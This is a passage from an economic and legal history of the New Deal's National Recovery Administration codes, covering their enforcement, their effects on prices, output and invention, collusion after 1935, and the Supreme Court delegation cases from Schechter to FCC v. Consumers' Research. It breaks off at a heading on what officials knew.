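More than 700 applications for codes reached Washington within six weeks, far more than officials could read closely. The National Recovery Administration's *Codes of Fair Competition* (1934) shows that the agency approved codes 151 to 195 between December 8 and December 31, and a later volume reaches code 329 on March 10. That is 179 codes in 93 days, or nearly two a day. To approve a code, Johnson and Roosevelt had to find that it would not permit monopoly or oppress small firms. Johnson's finding for the pencil code just repeats the language of the act.

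The agency eventually had about 4,500 staff. *Clarence Darrow and the National Recovery Review Board* (Hannon, 2010) reports that they had to oversee more than 550 industries with some 22 million workers and issued about 11,000 orders interpreting the codes. They relied on the code authorities for much of their information about costs, output and violations. In the First World War, by contrast, the Price Fixing Committee could use costs that the Federal Trade Commission had audited.

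Larger companies had the time and staff to run trade associations, so they tended to shape the codes and then administer them. In steel, the code authority was the board of directors of the American Iron and Steel Institute, which had drawn up and enforced many of the wartime prices. Kirat and Marty conclude that the government had no significant control over the codes and that neither small competitors nor consumers could balance the large firms' influence.

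### The Darrow board

By early 1934 small manufacturers were complaining to Congress that the codes were ruining them. Senators Gerald Nye and William Borah took up their case. Johnson agreed to an independent review, and on March 7 Roosevelt created the National Recovery Review Board, with the famous defence lawyer Clarence Darrow as chairman. Johnson expected Darrow to report to him, but Darrow persuaded Roosevelt to have the board report directly to the president.

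In less than four months the board held 57 public hearings, considered 3,375 complaints and examined 34 codes, which covered more than half of the workers under the system. It concluded that virtually all of these codes had given the most powerful companies an opportunity to gain or extend control of their industry. Small firms often had older equipment or little-known brands and survived by charging less. A minimum price based on what large companies charged took away that advantage. The board received more complaints about the film industry's code than about any other.

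Johnson called the first report superficial and inaccurate and told Roosevelt to abolish the board. He objected that its members had spent a few hours on codes that his staff had negotiated for weeks, and that they named few specific abuses he could correct. One board member, John Sinclair, partly agreed. He refused to sign the report and resigned, complaining that the board had no professional researchers and had heard mostly one side. Darrow damaged his own case by signing a separate statement that recommended socialised ownership of industry, which many readers took for the board's view.

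The Brookings Institution, which studied the codes in detail in 1935, also thought the board was badly equipped to establish facts. The board's hearings show what small firms complained about, but not how many firms the codes harmed or by how much. The board's explanation of the harm is more convincing than its evidence. It fits both the minimum prices in the codes and the influence of large companies over those who enforced them. Brookings still considered the board very important, because it kept the codes' problems in public view and dramatised the need for the agency to re-examine their results.

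On June 7, 1934, the agency issued a memorandum against price fixing. It said that new codes should allow minimum prices only in emergencies and should let filed prices take effect without a waiting period. Industries protested, and Johnson quickly explained that the policy did not change codes he and Roosevelt had already approved. The policy therefore had little effect, because most large industries already had approved codes.

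### The Blue Eagle and the enforcement of the codes

A firm that violated a code could be fined up to $500 for each day of the violation. The act reserved prison for other offences, such as breaking the president's regulations, but in October 1933 Roosevelt warned code violators that they could face up to six months in jail. Only courts could impose these penalties. Johnson disliked going to court and relied on public opinion instead.

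Johnson relied on the Blue Eagle, a patriotic emblem for companies that followed the rules. Because industry codes took months to write, in July 1933 Roosevelt asked every employer to sign a temporary agreement on wages and hours. Those who signed could display the eagle in their windows and advertisements, and the government urged consumers to buy only from them. Johnson predicted that losing the emblem would mean "economic death". Taylor's *Buy Now! Buy Here!* cites Johnson's claim that 96 percent of commercial and industrial firms had signed by November.

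The threat had little effect on Henry Ford, the best-known holdout. He refused to sign the car industry's code, and several states announced that they would stop buying Fords, but his company kept its market share. Ford was an unusual case, however, because newspapers reported that he already paid higher wages than the code required, while shoppers had no such explanation when a grocer's window had no eagle.

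The agency set up a compliance division only in October 1933, with 54 local offices and about 1,400 staff. After a written complaint, a field officer visited the firm and tried to persuade it to comply. If that failed, the local director called in the owner for a discussion. The next step was a closed hearing in Washington, where officials could ask the owner to sign a promise of better behaviour. If the owner continued to violate the code after that, Johnson's office sent a telegram ordering the firm to hand in its Blue Eagle at the post office. Government lawyers could then consider prosecution.

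Few cases got that far. The figures below cover the whole life of the codes.

| Stage | Cases |
|---|---|
| Complaints that local offices processed | 155,102 |
| Cases referred to the national compliance board | 7,136 |
| Cases referred to the agency's litigation division | 2,064 |
| Cases that reached the courts | 564 |

About one complaint in 275 led to a court case. The agency's lawyers feared that judges would find the act unconstitutional, so they looked for sympathetic courts. Their caution was reasonable, because among the district judges who ruled on the constitutional question, 80 percent of Democrats supported the agency and 71 percent of Republicans ruled against it.

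### Why companies stopped complying

Complaints about trade practices rose sharply in the spring of 1934, and contemporaries spoke of a compliance crisis. The penalties had not changed, and the agency had never punished many violators. Taylor and Klein argue that what changed was companies' expectations. In their model, a firm complies as long as

θ₁ × BE + θ₂ × F ≥ (πᵈ − π*) + γ

The left side is the punishment the firm expects. BE is the business it would lose along with its Blue Eagle, F is the legal penalty, and θ₁ and θ₂ are the probabilities the firm assigns to each. The right side is the gain from cheating. πᵈ is the firm's profit if it undercuts rivals who obey the code, π* is its profit if it obeys too, and γ is the cost of compliance, mainly higher wages.

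Suppose a hosiery mill could gain $5,000 by cheating, $3,000 from undercutting its rivals and $2,000 from paying lower wages. In September 1933 the owner thinks there is a 50 percent chance of losing the eagle, which would cost $10,000 in profit from lost sales, and a 20 percent chance of a $5,000 fine. The expected punishment is $6,000, so the mill complies. By April the owner has seen neighbouring mills cheat without being punished. He now sees a 5 percent chance of losing the eagle, which he thinks would cost only $2,000, and a 1 percent chance of the fine. The expected punishment has fallen to $150, although the law has not changed.

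The owners who least expect to be punished cheat first. When nothing happens to them, others come to expect less punishment and cheat too. In a private cartel, members can punish a cheat by cutting their own prices. Under the codes, a firm that retaliated this way risked breaking the law, so the system depended more on the government to punish cheats.

Reports from individual industries and towns match this sequence. David Mason, executive officer of the lumber code authority, said that most companies obeyed for many months because they feared what would happen if they didn't. A few then violated the code without punishment and encouraged their neighbours to do the same, and by June 1934 the code was practically ineffective. In Lincoln, Nebraska, the local compliance board resigned in December 1933 because Washington had not acted on its cases. The board estimated that only 30 percent of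 firms were complying, though nearly all displayed the Blue Eagle.

To measure how much companies valued the Blue Eagle emblem, Taylor and Klein checked 200 advertisements from eight newspapers each week. The share displaying the emblem peaked at 44 percent in the autumn of 1933, fell to about 22 percent by January 1934 and was around 5 percent a year later. Complaints about trade practices tended to be high when the share was low, with a correlation of about −0.6.

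This is suggestive, but the paper acknowledges that companies could have dropped the eagle because the codes were already failing, rather than the reverse. Complaints are also an imperfect measure of cheating, since people may stop complaining once they expect no response. Testimony from those who ran the codes is stronger evidence that expectations mattered.

The economist Barbara Alexander found that codes were harder to sustain in industries where firms' costs varied widely, because low-cost producers had the most to gain by undercutting. In the macaroni industry, the head of the code authority spent 1934 asking the agency to prosecute large companies he accused of violating the price rules. Officials disagreed about whether the rules were legal, and by January 1935 he was reporting that his members no longer believed the code could be enforced.

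The agency tried to restore fear with a few conspicuous cases. On February 28, 1934, the wife of Pennsylvania's governor publicly charged that sweatshops in hundreds of towns were displaying the Blue Eagle. The next day the agency called for 12 firms to lose the emblem and referred 11 of them for legal action. In April its chief lawyer proposed using "threats" and "tricks" against well-known local violators. The same month a New Jersey court sentenced an immigrant tailor, Jacob Maged, to 30 days in jail for pressing a suit for 35 cents when the code minimum was 40. He served three days, and the case did more to discredit the codes than to frighten larger violators.

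Johnson resigned in September 1934, and Roosevelt replaced him with a five-member board. Roosevelt then asked Congress to renew the act for two more years. Congress was still considering the bill on May 27, 1935, when the Supreme Court struck down the codes, 20 days before they would have expired.

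## What the industry codes did to prices, output and invention

The codes lasted less than two years, and many firms had stopped obeying them by the spring of 1934. Their effects are hard to measure because so much else changed in 1933. Within a few months Roosevelt closed and reopened the banks, took the dollar off gold and began a large programme of public works, all of which could raise prices and output even without the codes.

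Taylor and Klein report that average hourly wages in 25 manufacturing industries rose from 45 cents in June 1933 to 58.8 cents a year later, when about a fifth of the workforce was still unemployed. Prices are harder to interpret. Cole and Ohanian (2004), in *New Deal Policies and the Persistence of the Great Depression*, compared wholesale prices with the price of consumer services, which the codes affected less. Between February 1933 and May 1935, relative prices rose 45 percent for petroleum products, 19 percent for building materials and only 2 percent for cars.

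The coal industry provides a rough test of a code's effects. Producers of bituminous coal, the soft coal used in factories and power stations, agreed on a code with their miners, but producers of anthracite, a hard coal used mainly to heat homes, never did. Between February 1933 and May 1935, the relative price of bituminous coal rose 17 percent, while that of anthracite fell 19 percent. Real wages, measured against their long-run trend, rose by about a third in bituminous mining between 1933 and 1935 and fell by a tenth in anthracite. The comparison probably exaggerates the code's effect, because anthracite was also losing customers to oil and gas.

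### How the codes could have slowed the recovery

Cole and Ohanian wanted to explain why output per adult was still 27 percent below trend in 1939. Productivity had recovered by 1936, the banking panics were over, and the money supply was growing. They argued that in a competitive economy, unemployed workers would have accepted lower wages and firms would have hired them. They blamed the codes' central bargain, which let firms collude if they paid higher wages.

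In their model, the workers already employed in an industry propose a wage and a number of jobs. If the firms accept, they can act together as a monopoly. If they refuse, they can hire at the market wage, but the government will probably enforce antitrust law, and competition will then eliminate their monopoly profits.

Suppose an industry could earn $100 million a year by colluding and paying market wages. If the firms reject the workers' wage demand, they have a one in ten chance of colluding unpunished while paying market wages, so refusing is worth $10 million a year on average. The workers can therefore demand wages that leave the firms only slightly more than $10 million, and the firms will still accept.

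At the higher wage, firms employ fewer people. The workers with jobs have little reason to let more people in, because newcomers must receive the same pay and would reduce everyone else's gain. Some of those left out wait for a well-paid job to open, while others look for work in industries without a cartel, where wages fall. Those industries also become less productive, because the economy needs both kinds of goods and the cartels are producing less of theirs.

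Cole and Ohanian assumed that cartels covered 32 percent of the economy and set workers' bargaining power so that cartel wages would be 20 percent above the competitive level. They then ran the model starting in 1934, with and without the policy.

| Year | Actual output, % of trend | Model with cartels and high wages | Model with competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1934 | 64 | 77 | 87 |
| 1936 | 75 | 86 | 97 |
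| 1939 | 73 | 87 | 99 |

They concluded that the policies accounted for about 60 percent of the gap between actual output and trend. The share was only about half at the end of the period, in 1939, when output was 13 percent below trend in the cartel model and 27 percent below in reality.

In this model, collusion alone does little damage. Total output falls by about 3 percent if a quarter of industries collude but pay market wages, and by about 14 percent if workers can claim nearly all of the gains. The 60 percent figure therefore mostly reflects the effect of tying collusion to high wages. It also covers more than the codes, because the model keeps the policy in place until 1939. Cole and Ohanian justified this by citing weak antitrust enforcement after 1935 and the National Labor Relations Act of that year, which strengthened unions.

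The model reproduces high wages because Cole and Ohanian set it up to, assuming that wages would have been near normal without the policy. Their list of cartelised industries also relies partly on the Darrow board, which was poorly equipped to establish facts. Papadimitriou and Hannsgen, in *The New New Deal Fracas*, object that many industries had cartels before the codes and that employers flouted the labour rules. If the first objection is right, the codes changed less than the model assumes. The second objection is harder to reconcile with a 31 percent rise in hourly pay in one year.

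### How higher prices could have helped

John Maynard Keynes made a simpler objection in an open letter to Roosevelt in December 1933, which the economist George Selgin quotes in a critical history for the Cato Institute. Keynes welcomed price rises caused by higher spending, since output would rise too, but he warned that raising prices by restricting output would hold back the recovery.

In *Was the New Deal Contractionary?*, Eggertsson (2012) argued that restricting competition can increase output when interest rates are at zero and prices are falling. The argument depends on the real interest rate, which is the stated rate minus expected inflation. In January 1933, three-month Treasury debt had a stated rate of 0.05 percent. But if people expected prices to fall by 10 percent in a year, the real rate was about 10 percent, and the Federal Reserve could hardly cut the stated rate any further.

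Suppose a mill owner has the cash to buy a $10,000 machine. If machine prices are falling by 10 percent a year, waiting a year saves $1,000. Other owners wait too, so spending falls and firms cut their prices again. But if the owner hears that every industry is writing a code to raise prices, and expects the machine to cost $10,100 next year, waiting would cost $100, so the owner buys now. In normal times the central bank would raise interest rates to prevent the inflation, and the codes would only reduce output.

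In the model in Eggertsson's 2006 version of the paper, output without the codes is 30 percent below normal and prices fall by 10 percent a year. Adding a policy that matches Cole and Ohanian's wage evidence leaves output 4.5 percent below normal, with inflation of 1.3 percent. The codes therefore raise output in the model by about 25 percentage points. If firms can adjust all their prices immediately, the same policy reduces output by 8.5 percent.

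Two assumptions explain most of the difference between the papers. Cole and Ohanian let prices adjust freely, whereas Eggertsson assumed that many firms change theirs only occasionally. Cole and Ohanian also treated the shocks behind the Depression as largely over by 1933. Eggertsson assumed that the shocks continued and that the economy therefore needed a real interest rate below zero to recover. Without those continuing shocks, the codes reduce output in his model too.

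The timing of the recovery does not clearly support either side. Wholesale prices and industrial production turned up in March 1933, before the act passed and months before the first code. Eggertsson points out that by late April newspapers were reporting the plan to raise prices, so businesses could have anticipated it. But Roosevelt also left the gold standard that April, which gave people another reason to expect inflation. Eggertsson's paper leaves out that effect. If the weaker dollar had already stopped people from expecting prices to fall, the codes would have done less good and still done their usual harm.

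The result also depends on how long people expect the slump to last. It requires that

γ(1 − β(1 − γ)) > σκ(1 − γ)

where γ is the chance that the slump ends in any quarter and β is the weight people give to the next quarter compared with this one. The other two terms measure how strongly spending responds to the real interest rate (σ) and how strongly prices respond to output (κ). With the 2006 values, the left side is 0.0107 and the right side is 0.0080, so the condition holds. Those values imply an expected slump of ten quarters. If it were twelve quarters and nothing else changed, the condition would fail.

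Ji (2021), in *The Effect of New Deal Policies Revisited*, used data to test whether the New Deal policies raised or reduced output, and found that they were probably contractionary. This is a reason to doubt Eggertsson's conclusion that they raised output in the 1930s, but not his point that deflation can reverse the usual effect of a cartel.

The two sides also disagree about how weak the recovery was. Output grew by 39 percent between 1933 and 1937, faster than in any other four peacetime years in American history. Cole and Ohanian treated 1929 output as normal and found that output was still far below trend a decade later. Eggertsson estimated that 1929 output was 10 percent above trend, and that output would have returned to trend in 1938 without the 1937–38 recession.

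### Output and jobs under the codes

Because the New Deal's many policies may have had opposite effects, Neumann and Taylor's *The Effect of Institutional Regime Change Within the New Deal* divides the years from 1933 to 1939 into six periods, treating the temporary Blue Eagle agreement separately from the industry codes. For each of 11 industries, they used past employment, hours, wages, prices and output to predict later values. They checked whether departures from these predictions coincided with changes in the rules, after allowing for monetary and fiscal policy. They concluded that Roosevelt's early banking and currency reforms helped the recovery and that the National Industrial Recovery Act slowed it.

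Manufacturing output was 6 percent lower in June 1935, just after the codes ended, than in June 1933, when the act passed. It then rose nearly 41 percent by April 1937. These figures make the codes look worse than they probably were. June 1933 was unusually busy, partly because manufacturers were building stocks before the codes raised their costs. The government and the Federal Reserve were also stimulating the economy after the codes ended.

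Selgin cites estimates by Jason Taylor that separate the codes' effect on employment from that of other policies. The Blue Eagle agreement created about 1.34 million jobs by shortening the working week, though it cut total hours worked by over 9 percent. The industry codes alone would have destroyed almost as many jobs, but monetary and fiscal stimulus offset much of this loss.

Selgin also draws on the economic historian Christopher Hanes, who found that the codes and union activity could fully explain the unusual rise in wages after 1933. This finding strengthens the evidence that the codes raised labour costs, but it does not settle Eggertsson's dispute with Cole and Ohanian, because both models assume that the policies raised wages.

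### Why some industries colluded and others failed

Studies of the whole economy can't show whether the firms in a particular industry stopped competing. Cement is a good industry to study because it is heavy and expensive to ship, so each plant competes mainly with its neighbours. Suppose two neighbouring plants charge $1.50 a barrel. If one plant's fuel costs rise and it raises its price to $1.60, the other can also charge more without losing customers. If both follow an agreed price, one plant's fuel costs should no longer affect what the other charges.

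*Cementing the case for collusion under the National Recovery Administration* (Chicu, Vickers and Ziebarth, 2013) tested for collusion in the cement industry using plant-level records from 1929, 1931, 1933 and 1935. Before the code, a plant charged more when its nearest neighbour had higher costs. Under the code, this relationship disappeared. That is more direct evidence of collusion than a rise in prices, which could have come from higher wages or demand. It does not measure how much more buyers paid for cement.

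Cement makers could cooperate more easily than companies in most industries. Their product was nearly uniform, so they had little to agree on besides price. The same companies also competed in many local markets, so one that undercut a rival in one town could expect the rival to retaliate in several others. Chicu and Ziebarth (2013), in *Multi-market contact and competition*, found that prices were around 4.3 percent higher where contact across markets was one standard deviation greater (a measure of how much plants typically differ).

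Collusion is also easier when a few firms make most of the sales. Alexander (1994), in *The Impact of the National Industrial Recovery Act on Cartel Formation*, used census data to estimate how concentrated an industry had to be before its firms could collude profitably. The threshold was 60 percent in 1933 but had disappeared by 1935, as one would expect if the codes had let even fragmented industries form cartels. But it could also have disappeared because collusion was failing everywhere, even in concentrated industries, so the cement study is a useful check.

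Large cost differences between firms made collusion harder, as the macaroni makers had found. In such industries, small, high-cost firms sometimes wrote the codes to protect themselves, mistakenly believing that the federal government would enforce them.

A code's effects also depended on its wording. Cole and Ohanian note that some codes required a waiting period before a price cut took effect, which gave the code authority and rival firms time to persuade the firm to withdraw the cut. Matthew Krepps examined the importance of such open price filing in a 1997 study of the codes. But these clauses worked only while firms expected punishment for violations. Taylor and Klein found that output and wages in individual industries varied with public confidence in the Blue Eagle.

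The compliance crisis of 1934 is a problem for Cole and Ohanian's model, in which the cartels keep working for six years. They can reply that relative prices in many industries stayed high. Bituminous coal, for example, was about as expensive in May 1935 as in June 1934. But higher wages could keep prices up after collusion had failed, so high prices alone do not show that a cartel survived.

Some economists have defended the cartels on efficiency grounds. George Bittlingmayer argued in 1995 that they cut costs, which offset some of the usual harm. Competitors might save money by sharing distribution, for example, or by adopting common standards. But Imahie, Nishida and colleagues (2026) found evidence against this in a neighbouring industry, ready-mixed concrete in Japan, where cartels are legal. Productivity rose when a cartel collapsed, especially at the less productive plants, and forming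 a cartel did not improve it.

### Patent pools and invention

A cartel could also affect what firms invented. When several companies hold patents on parts of the same product, each can sue to stop the others from making it. They can avoid this by forming a patent pool, in which members may use one another's patents and often license them to outsiders as a package. But a pool can weaken the incentive to invent, because members share the benefits of each improvement and no longer fear that a rival will overtake them.

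The government tolerated patent pools for much of the 1930s, although the codes did not create them. *Patent Pools, Competition, and Innovation* (Lampe and Moser, 2016) uses this period to study pools in 20 industries. A 2013 version of the paper describes the data, which cover 75,396 American patent applications between 1921 and 1948. The Patent Office sorts inventions into narrow fields called subclasses. Lampe and Moser compared 433 subclasses containing pooled patents with 828 subclasses that patent examiners had marked as closely related.

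The method compares the change over time in fields with a patent pool to the change in related fields without one. Suppose patent applications in a field with a pool fall from 20 a year to 15 after the pool forms, while applications in a related field fall from 20 to 18. If both fields would have changed in the same way without the pool, the pool accounts for three of the five applications lost each year.

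Lampe and Moser found that patent applications in a field fell by 14 percent for each additional patent from that field included in a pool. The counts cover the whole industry, and about 97 percent of the inventions came from outside the pools, so the decline was not just due to members filing fewer patents to use against one another.

The estimated decline was still 11 percent when patents that later inventors cited often were given more weight, a check on whether firms had merely stopped patenting minor inventions. Patenting had not already been falling in these fields before the pools formed, and the two groups had followed similar trends, apart from a small rise in applications the year before. The gap then widened gradually, and the estimates were consistently negative and statistically significant from six years after a pool's creation.

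Nearly all of the decline came from fields in which the pool had combined the patents of competing firms. An earlier version, *Do Patent Pools Encourage Innovation?*, linked the decline to technologies that could replace one another. This suggests that the loss of competition caused it, since pooling also reduced lawsuits and licence fees in the other fields, where there was no similar decline. Court records suggest two reasons why outsiders also invented less. An outsider accused of infringement could face all the members at once, and some pools came with agreements to divide markets, which made it harder for new firms to enter.

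Colour film is an example that does not rely on patent counts. In the early 1930s, Eastman Kodak and Technicolor were separately developing a way to shoot colour films on a single strip of film. This would have been cheaper than using Technicolor's existing cameras, which exposed three strips at once. After the companies pooled their patents in 1934, the work slowed. Kodak brought out a single-strip colour negative for the film industry in 1950, after the Justice Department challenged the arrangement.

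The study covers pools that formed when enforcement was weak, so it cannot show what a closely supervised pool would have done. It is not a test of the codes either, because the period of tolerance lasted until 1938, but the results also held for pools formed before the codes ended. Patent counts would miss inventions that firms keep secret. They would also miss any speedup in bringing a product to market, which a pool might achieve even if later improvements slow down. Companies may also tend to pool their patents when a technology is close to maturity and invention is about to slow anyway. The similar earlier trends make this less likely but don't rule it out.

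Lampe and Moser's comparison implies only that the fields with pools would have produced more inventions without them. It does not imply that invention stopped across the economy, and the economic historian Alexander Field found large productivity gains during the 1930s in industries from railways to telephones.

### Collusion after 1935

When the Supreme Court struck down the codes in May 1935, firms lost their permission to collude but kept their trade associations and much of what they had learned about one another. The most striking evidence that some kept colluding comes from the steel industry. Over the next year, the Interior Department received identical bids from steel companies on 257 occasions, according to Cole and Ohanian. Interior Secretary Harold Ickes complained to Roosevelt. Some bids were 50 percent above foreign prices, so Ickes ordered German steel. Roosevelt cancelled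 the contract under pressure from the steelmakers and their workers' union, and the attorney general said he would not prosecute the companies.

Cement makers behaved similarly. In April 1936 eleven companies submitted sealed bids to supply an Army engineers' office in Tucumcari, New Mexico, and all of them bid $3.286854 a barrel.

Both industries used basing-point pricing, which EBSCO describes in an article on cement. Mills quoted a delivered price that included freight from an agreed location, the basing point, wherever the cement came from. For example, if the price at the nearest basing point is $1.50 a barrel and rail freight from there to a building site is 40 cents, every mill quotes $1.90, even one next to the site that could deliver for 5 cents.

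Cole and Ohanian describe basing points as a practice that the steel industry adopted under the codes and kept afterwards, but United States Steel had used a version of the system decades earlier. The codes gave the system legal force and probably made it easier to maintain. The identical bids of 1936 are therefore good evidence of collusion but weaker evidence that the codes caused it.

Alexander's results suggest that the codes had a lasting effect. The concentration threshold for collusion was 60 percent in 1933, vanished in 1935, and returned at 38 percent in 1937. This fits the idea that firms find it easier to continue a cartel than to start one. The codes may have helped firms form cartels that could not have started otherwise and that then outlasted the codes. But weak antitrust enforcement could have had the same effect. The Justice Department brought an average of 6.5 antitrust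 cases a year between 1935 and 1938, about half its rate in the 1920s.

Collusion probably survived mainly in concentrated industries with standard products, where firms could easily compare prices. In lumber and macaroni, firms were openly breaking the rules before the Court ruled. The rapid growth of manufacturing after 1935 also makes it unlikely that most of the code cartels continued at full strength.

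By 1938 Roosevelt was blaming a "concealed cartel system" for the country's economic difficulties. That March he chose Thurman Arnold, a Yale law professor, to run the Justice Department's Antitrust Division. The department brought 57 new cases between 1935 and 1939. It brought 223 over the next five years and won about 80 percent of them.

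## The courts and the codes: Schechter and Socony-Vacuum

Two Supreme Court cases that grew out of the New Deal codes still shape how the United States can permit competitors to cooperate. In 1935 the Court struck down the codes and limited what Congress can authorise. In 1940 it upheld the convictions of oil companies that had propped up gasoline prices with the knowledge of federal officials.

### The Brooklyn poultry business

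The Schechter family ran two wholesale poultry slaughterhouses in Brooklyn. They bought live chickens from agents at the city's markets and railway terminals, trucked them to the slaughterhouses and sold them to local butchers and shops, usually within a day. New York was the country's largest market for live poultry, and 96 percent of the birds came from other states, but the Schechters sold none across state lines.

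Roosevelt approved a code for the city's live poultry trade in April 1934. It set a 40-hour week, a minimum wage of 50 cents an hour and a minimum number of workers for each slaughterhouse, based on its sales. It also required "straight killing", which meant that a butcher had to take whatever birds came out of a coop or half coop, apart from the culls. The government's lawyers argued that if the first buyers could pick the best chickens, the rest would sell for less and lower prices generally.

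In *A. L. A. Schechter Poultry Corp. v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court reviewed the Schechters' convictions for 18 violations of the code and for conspiracy to commit them. Ten of the violations were for letting customers choose individual chickens, and two concerned wages and hours. The Schechters had also sold an unfit chicken to a butcher, sold birds without inspection, sold to unlicensed dealers, and filed false price reports or failed to file them. An appeals court threw out the wage and hour counts but upheld the rest. On May 27, 1935, all nine justices voted to overturn the remaining convictions.

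### Why the codes were unconstitutional

The Constitution gives Congress the power to make laws. Congress can leave the details to officials, but it has to give them a standard to apply. The only one Chief Justice Hughes found in the National Industrial Recovery Act was the phrase "fair competition", which the act did not define. In ordinary law, unfair competition mostly meant passing off one's goods as a rival's, and the codes went far beyond that. The aims listed in the act's opening section ranged from raising purchasing power to conserving natural resources, and almost any rule could serve one of them.

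The government pointed out that the Federal Trade Commission also enforced a vague phrase, "unfair methods of competition". Hughes replied that the commission had to bring a complaint, hold a hearing and base its findings on evidence, and that courts then reviewed the result. The recovery act required no comparable procedure. It required the president to make two findings, but these set few limits. One concerned only who had proposed the code, and the other ruled out only codes that promoted monopoly or oppressed small firms.

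The government also argued that the Depression justified unusual measures. Hughes answered that "extraordinary conditions do not create or enlarge constitutional power". When the government argued that the codes were a cooperative effort by industry, he replied that they did more than give immunity to firms that joined voluntarily. They also bound firms that had never agreed to them, and breaking them was a crime.

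Justice Cardozo's separate opinion is more useful to anyone drafting a new law. He would have let the president ban practices that an inquiry had shown to be unfair or oppressive, and he saw no harm in consulting trade associations about them, since "it is prudent as well as usual to take counsel of the dwellers" before cleaning a house. He objected to letting codes contain whatever might help an industry prosper, which he called "delegation running riot".

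The Court also ruled that Congress had no power over the Schechters' business. The Constitution lets Congress regulate commerce among the states, and the Court held that the chickens had left that commerce once they reached Brooklyn. Wages in a slaughterhouse might affect prices elsewhere, but only indirectly. Hughes wrote that if an indirect effect were enough, Congress could control nearly everything people did.

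This second ground did not last. From 1937 the Court upheld federal laws on unions, wages and farm output that reached well into local business, so Congress could set wages at a Brooklyn slaughterhouse. But the Court never overruled its holding on delegation, so Congress could not simply pass the 1933 act again.

### Hot oil, coal and private lawmakers

The Court had struck down another part of the recovery act in January 1935, in *Panama Refining Co. v. Ryan*. Texas and other states limited how much oil each well could produce, and the act let the president ban interstate shipments of "hot oil" pumped in violation of those limits. Congress had defined precisely what the president could ban, but the Court held that it had not said when he should impose the ban. Cardozo, the only dissenter, thought the president's choice was narrow enough. About six weeks later, Congress fixed the defect by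 passing the Connally Act, which banned the shipments directly.

After the codes collapsed, Congress passed a law that let the largest coal producers and a majority of miners agree on maximum hours that bound every mine. The Court struck it down in *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), partly because it gave private parties power over companies whose interests were often opposed to their own.

Suppose a law lets any two of a county's three quarries set the working week for all three. The two largest have new machines and can fill their orders in 40 hours. The third has an old crusher and runs it for 55 hours. If the large quarries vote for a 40-hour limit, the third loses over a quarter of its output, and the customers it can no longer supply have to buy from the quarries that voted for the limit. The owners of the large quarries may want their workers to rest, but they profit from the rule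 either way. A county official who set the same limit could be just as wrong, but would not gain customers from it.

In 1937 Congress passed a new coal law under which boards of producers proposed minimum prices and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them. The Supreme Court upheld the law in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940), which showed that it did not object to minimum prices as such. Coal buyers still faced a price floor that producers had helped design, so a constitutional law can still operate much like a cartel.

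### Where the Court stands on delegation

In *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court applied both lines of cases to a fund that subsidises telephone and internet service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. Telecommunications companies pay a percentage of their expected quarterly revenue into the fund. A private non-profit, owned by an association of those companies, estimates the fund's costs and adds up the companies' revenue forecasts. The Federal Communications Commission reviews the figures and publishes a rate, which takes effect if the commission makes no change within 14 days.

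An appeals court had found the arrangement unconstitutional because it combined a loose delegation to the commission with a second one to the private company. The Supreme Court reversed, six to three. Justice Kagan wrote for the majority that Congress must supply an "intelligible principle" by making clear the general policy an agency should pursue and the limits of its power. The statute did this by naming the beneficiaries, describing the services they should get, and limiting contributions to what was sufficient to pay for those services. Kagan added that an agency needs more guidance when its decisions affect the whole economy than when they settle a narrow technical question.

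The majority contrasted the two coal cases to assess the role of the private company that ran the telephone fund. The 1935 coal law had let producers make the rules, while the 1937 law had them advise an agency that decided. The majority concluded that the company only advised, because the commission could revise its figures and made the final decision.

This test depends on who has the legal power to decide, not how carefully they use it. The National Recovery Administration's hurried approvals would probably satisfy the rule against private lawmaking today, although the codes would still fail for lack of a standard. A court's finding that a permission is valid is therefore poor evidence that anyone supervised it properly.

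According to a Harvard Law Review comment, *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, the Court has struck down statutes for delegating legislative power to the executive only twice, both times in 1935. Four justices had signalled in 2019 that they wanted a stricter rule, and the comment describes the 2025 decision as another disappointment for supporters of that change. The Cato Institute argues that none of the Court's precedents prevents it from striking down a delegation in a future case. That is true, but given the results of the past 90 years, a challenge would probably fail.

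A loosely worded statute carries other risks. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, suggests that the majority kept the old test because the Court had already restrained agencies in two ways. It had stopped deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear statutes, and it had begun to require clear authorisation from Congress for decisions of great economic or political importance. An agency that relied on an old, general statute to authorise an industry-wide agreement would probably lose on one of these grounds before a court reached the delegation question.

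### The gasoline buying programme

The oil industry had its own code, which Interior Secretary Harold Ickes administered. In the autumn of 1933 Ickes told the industry's planning committee that its task was to stabilise the business "upon a profitable basis". The main obstacle was a surplus of cheap gasoline. Small independent refiners had little storage and few regular customers, so they sold their gasoline, known in the trade as "distress gasoline", at whatever price they could get.

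The code allowed large companies to buy up the surplus if the government approved, and in 1934 Ickes approved four such programmes. They were short-lived, partly because the Justice Department questioned their legality. That July Ickes also wrote to Charles Arnott, a vice-president of Socony-Vacuum, authorising him to set up local committees to end price wars at filling stations. Arnott concluded that retail prices would not stay stable unless wholesale prices did.

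In February 1935 a committee that Arnott had appointed worked out a new buying programme, which started on March 7. The Supreme Court's *U. S. v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co* describes how it worked. Each month a trade association official counted the surplus, usually 600 to 800 railway tank cars. Each large company took responsibility for one or more small refiners, known as its "dancing partners", and bought their surplus at the "fair going market price". No company signed a contract or faced a penalty for staying out. A parallel programme dealt with the surplus from East Texas.

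These purchases could raise prices in a much larger market. Independent refiners made most of the sales on the spot market, where buyers paid for gasoline for immediate delivery. According to the indictment, spot sales made up less than 5 percent of the gasoline sold in the Midwest, but trade journals published the spot prices, and most contracts between large oil companies and wholesalers used them. In 1935 the companies that later stood trial bought about 64 million gallons from the main group of independents. The companies accused in the case sold over 900 million gallons to Midwestern wholesalers. If the spot price rose by one cent a gallon and the contracts passed it on in full, the purchases would cost $640,000 more and the sales would bring in an extra $9 million.

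| Date | Spot price in Oklahoma, cents per gallon | Average filling station price in 28 Midwestern cities, before tax |
|---|---|---|
| March 4, 1935 | 4.375 | 12.56 |
| April 15, 1935 | 5.125 | 13.26 |
| June 3, 1935 | 5.625 | 13.56 |
| January 20, 1936 | 6.125 | 13.93 |

The programme was not the only cause of the rise. The Connally Act began to cut off hot oil in the same month, and national demand for gasoline was 7 percent higher in 1935 than in 1934. Nobody at the trial tried to say how much of the rise the purchases caused.

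### What officials knew

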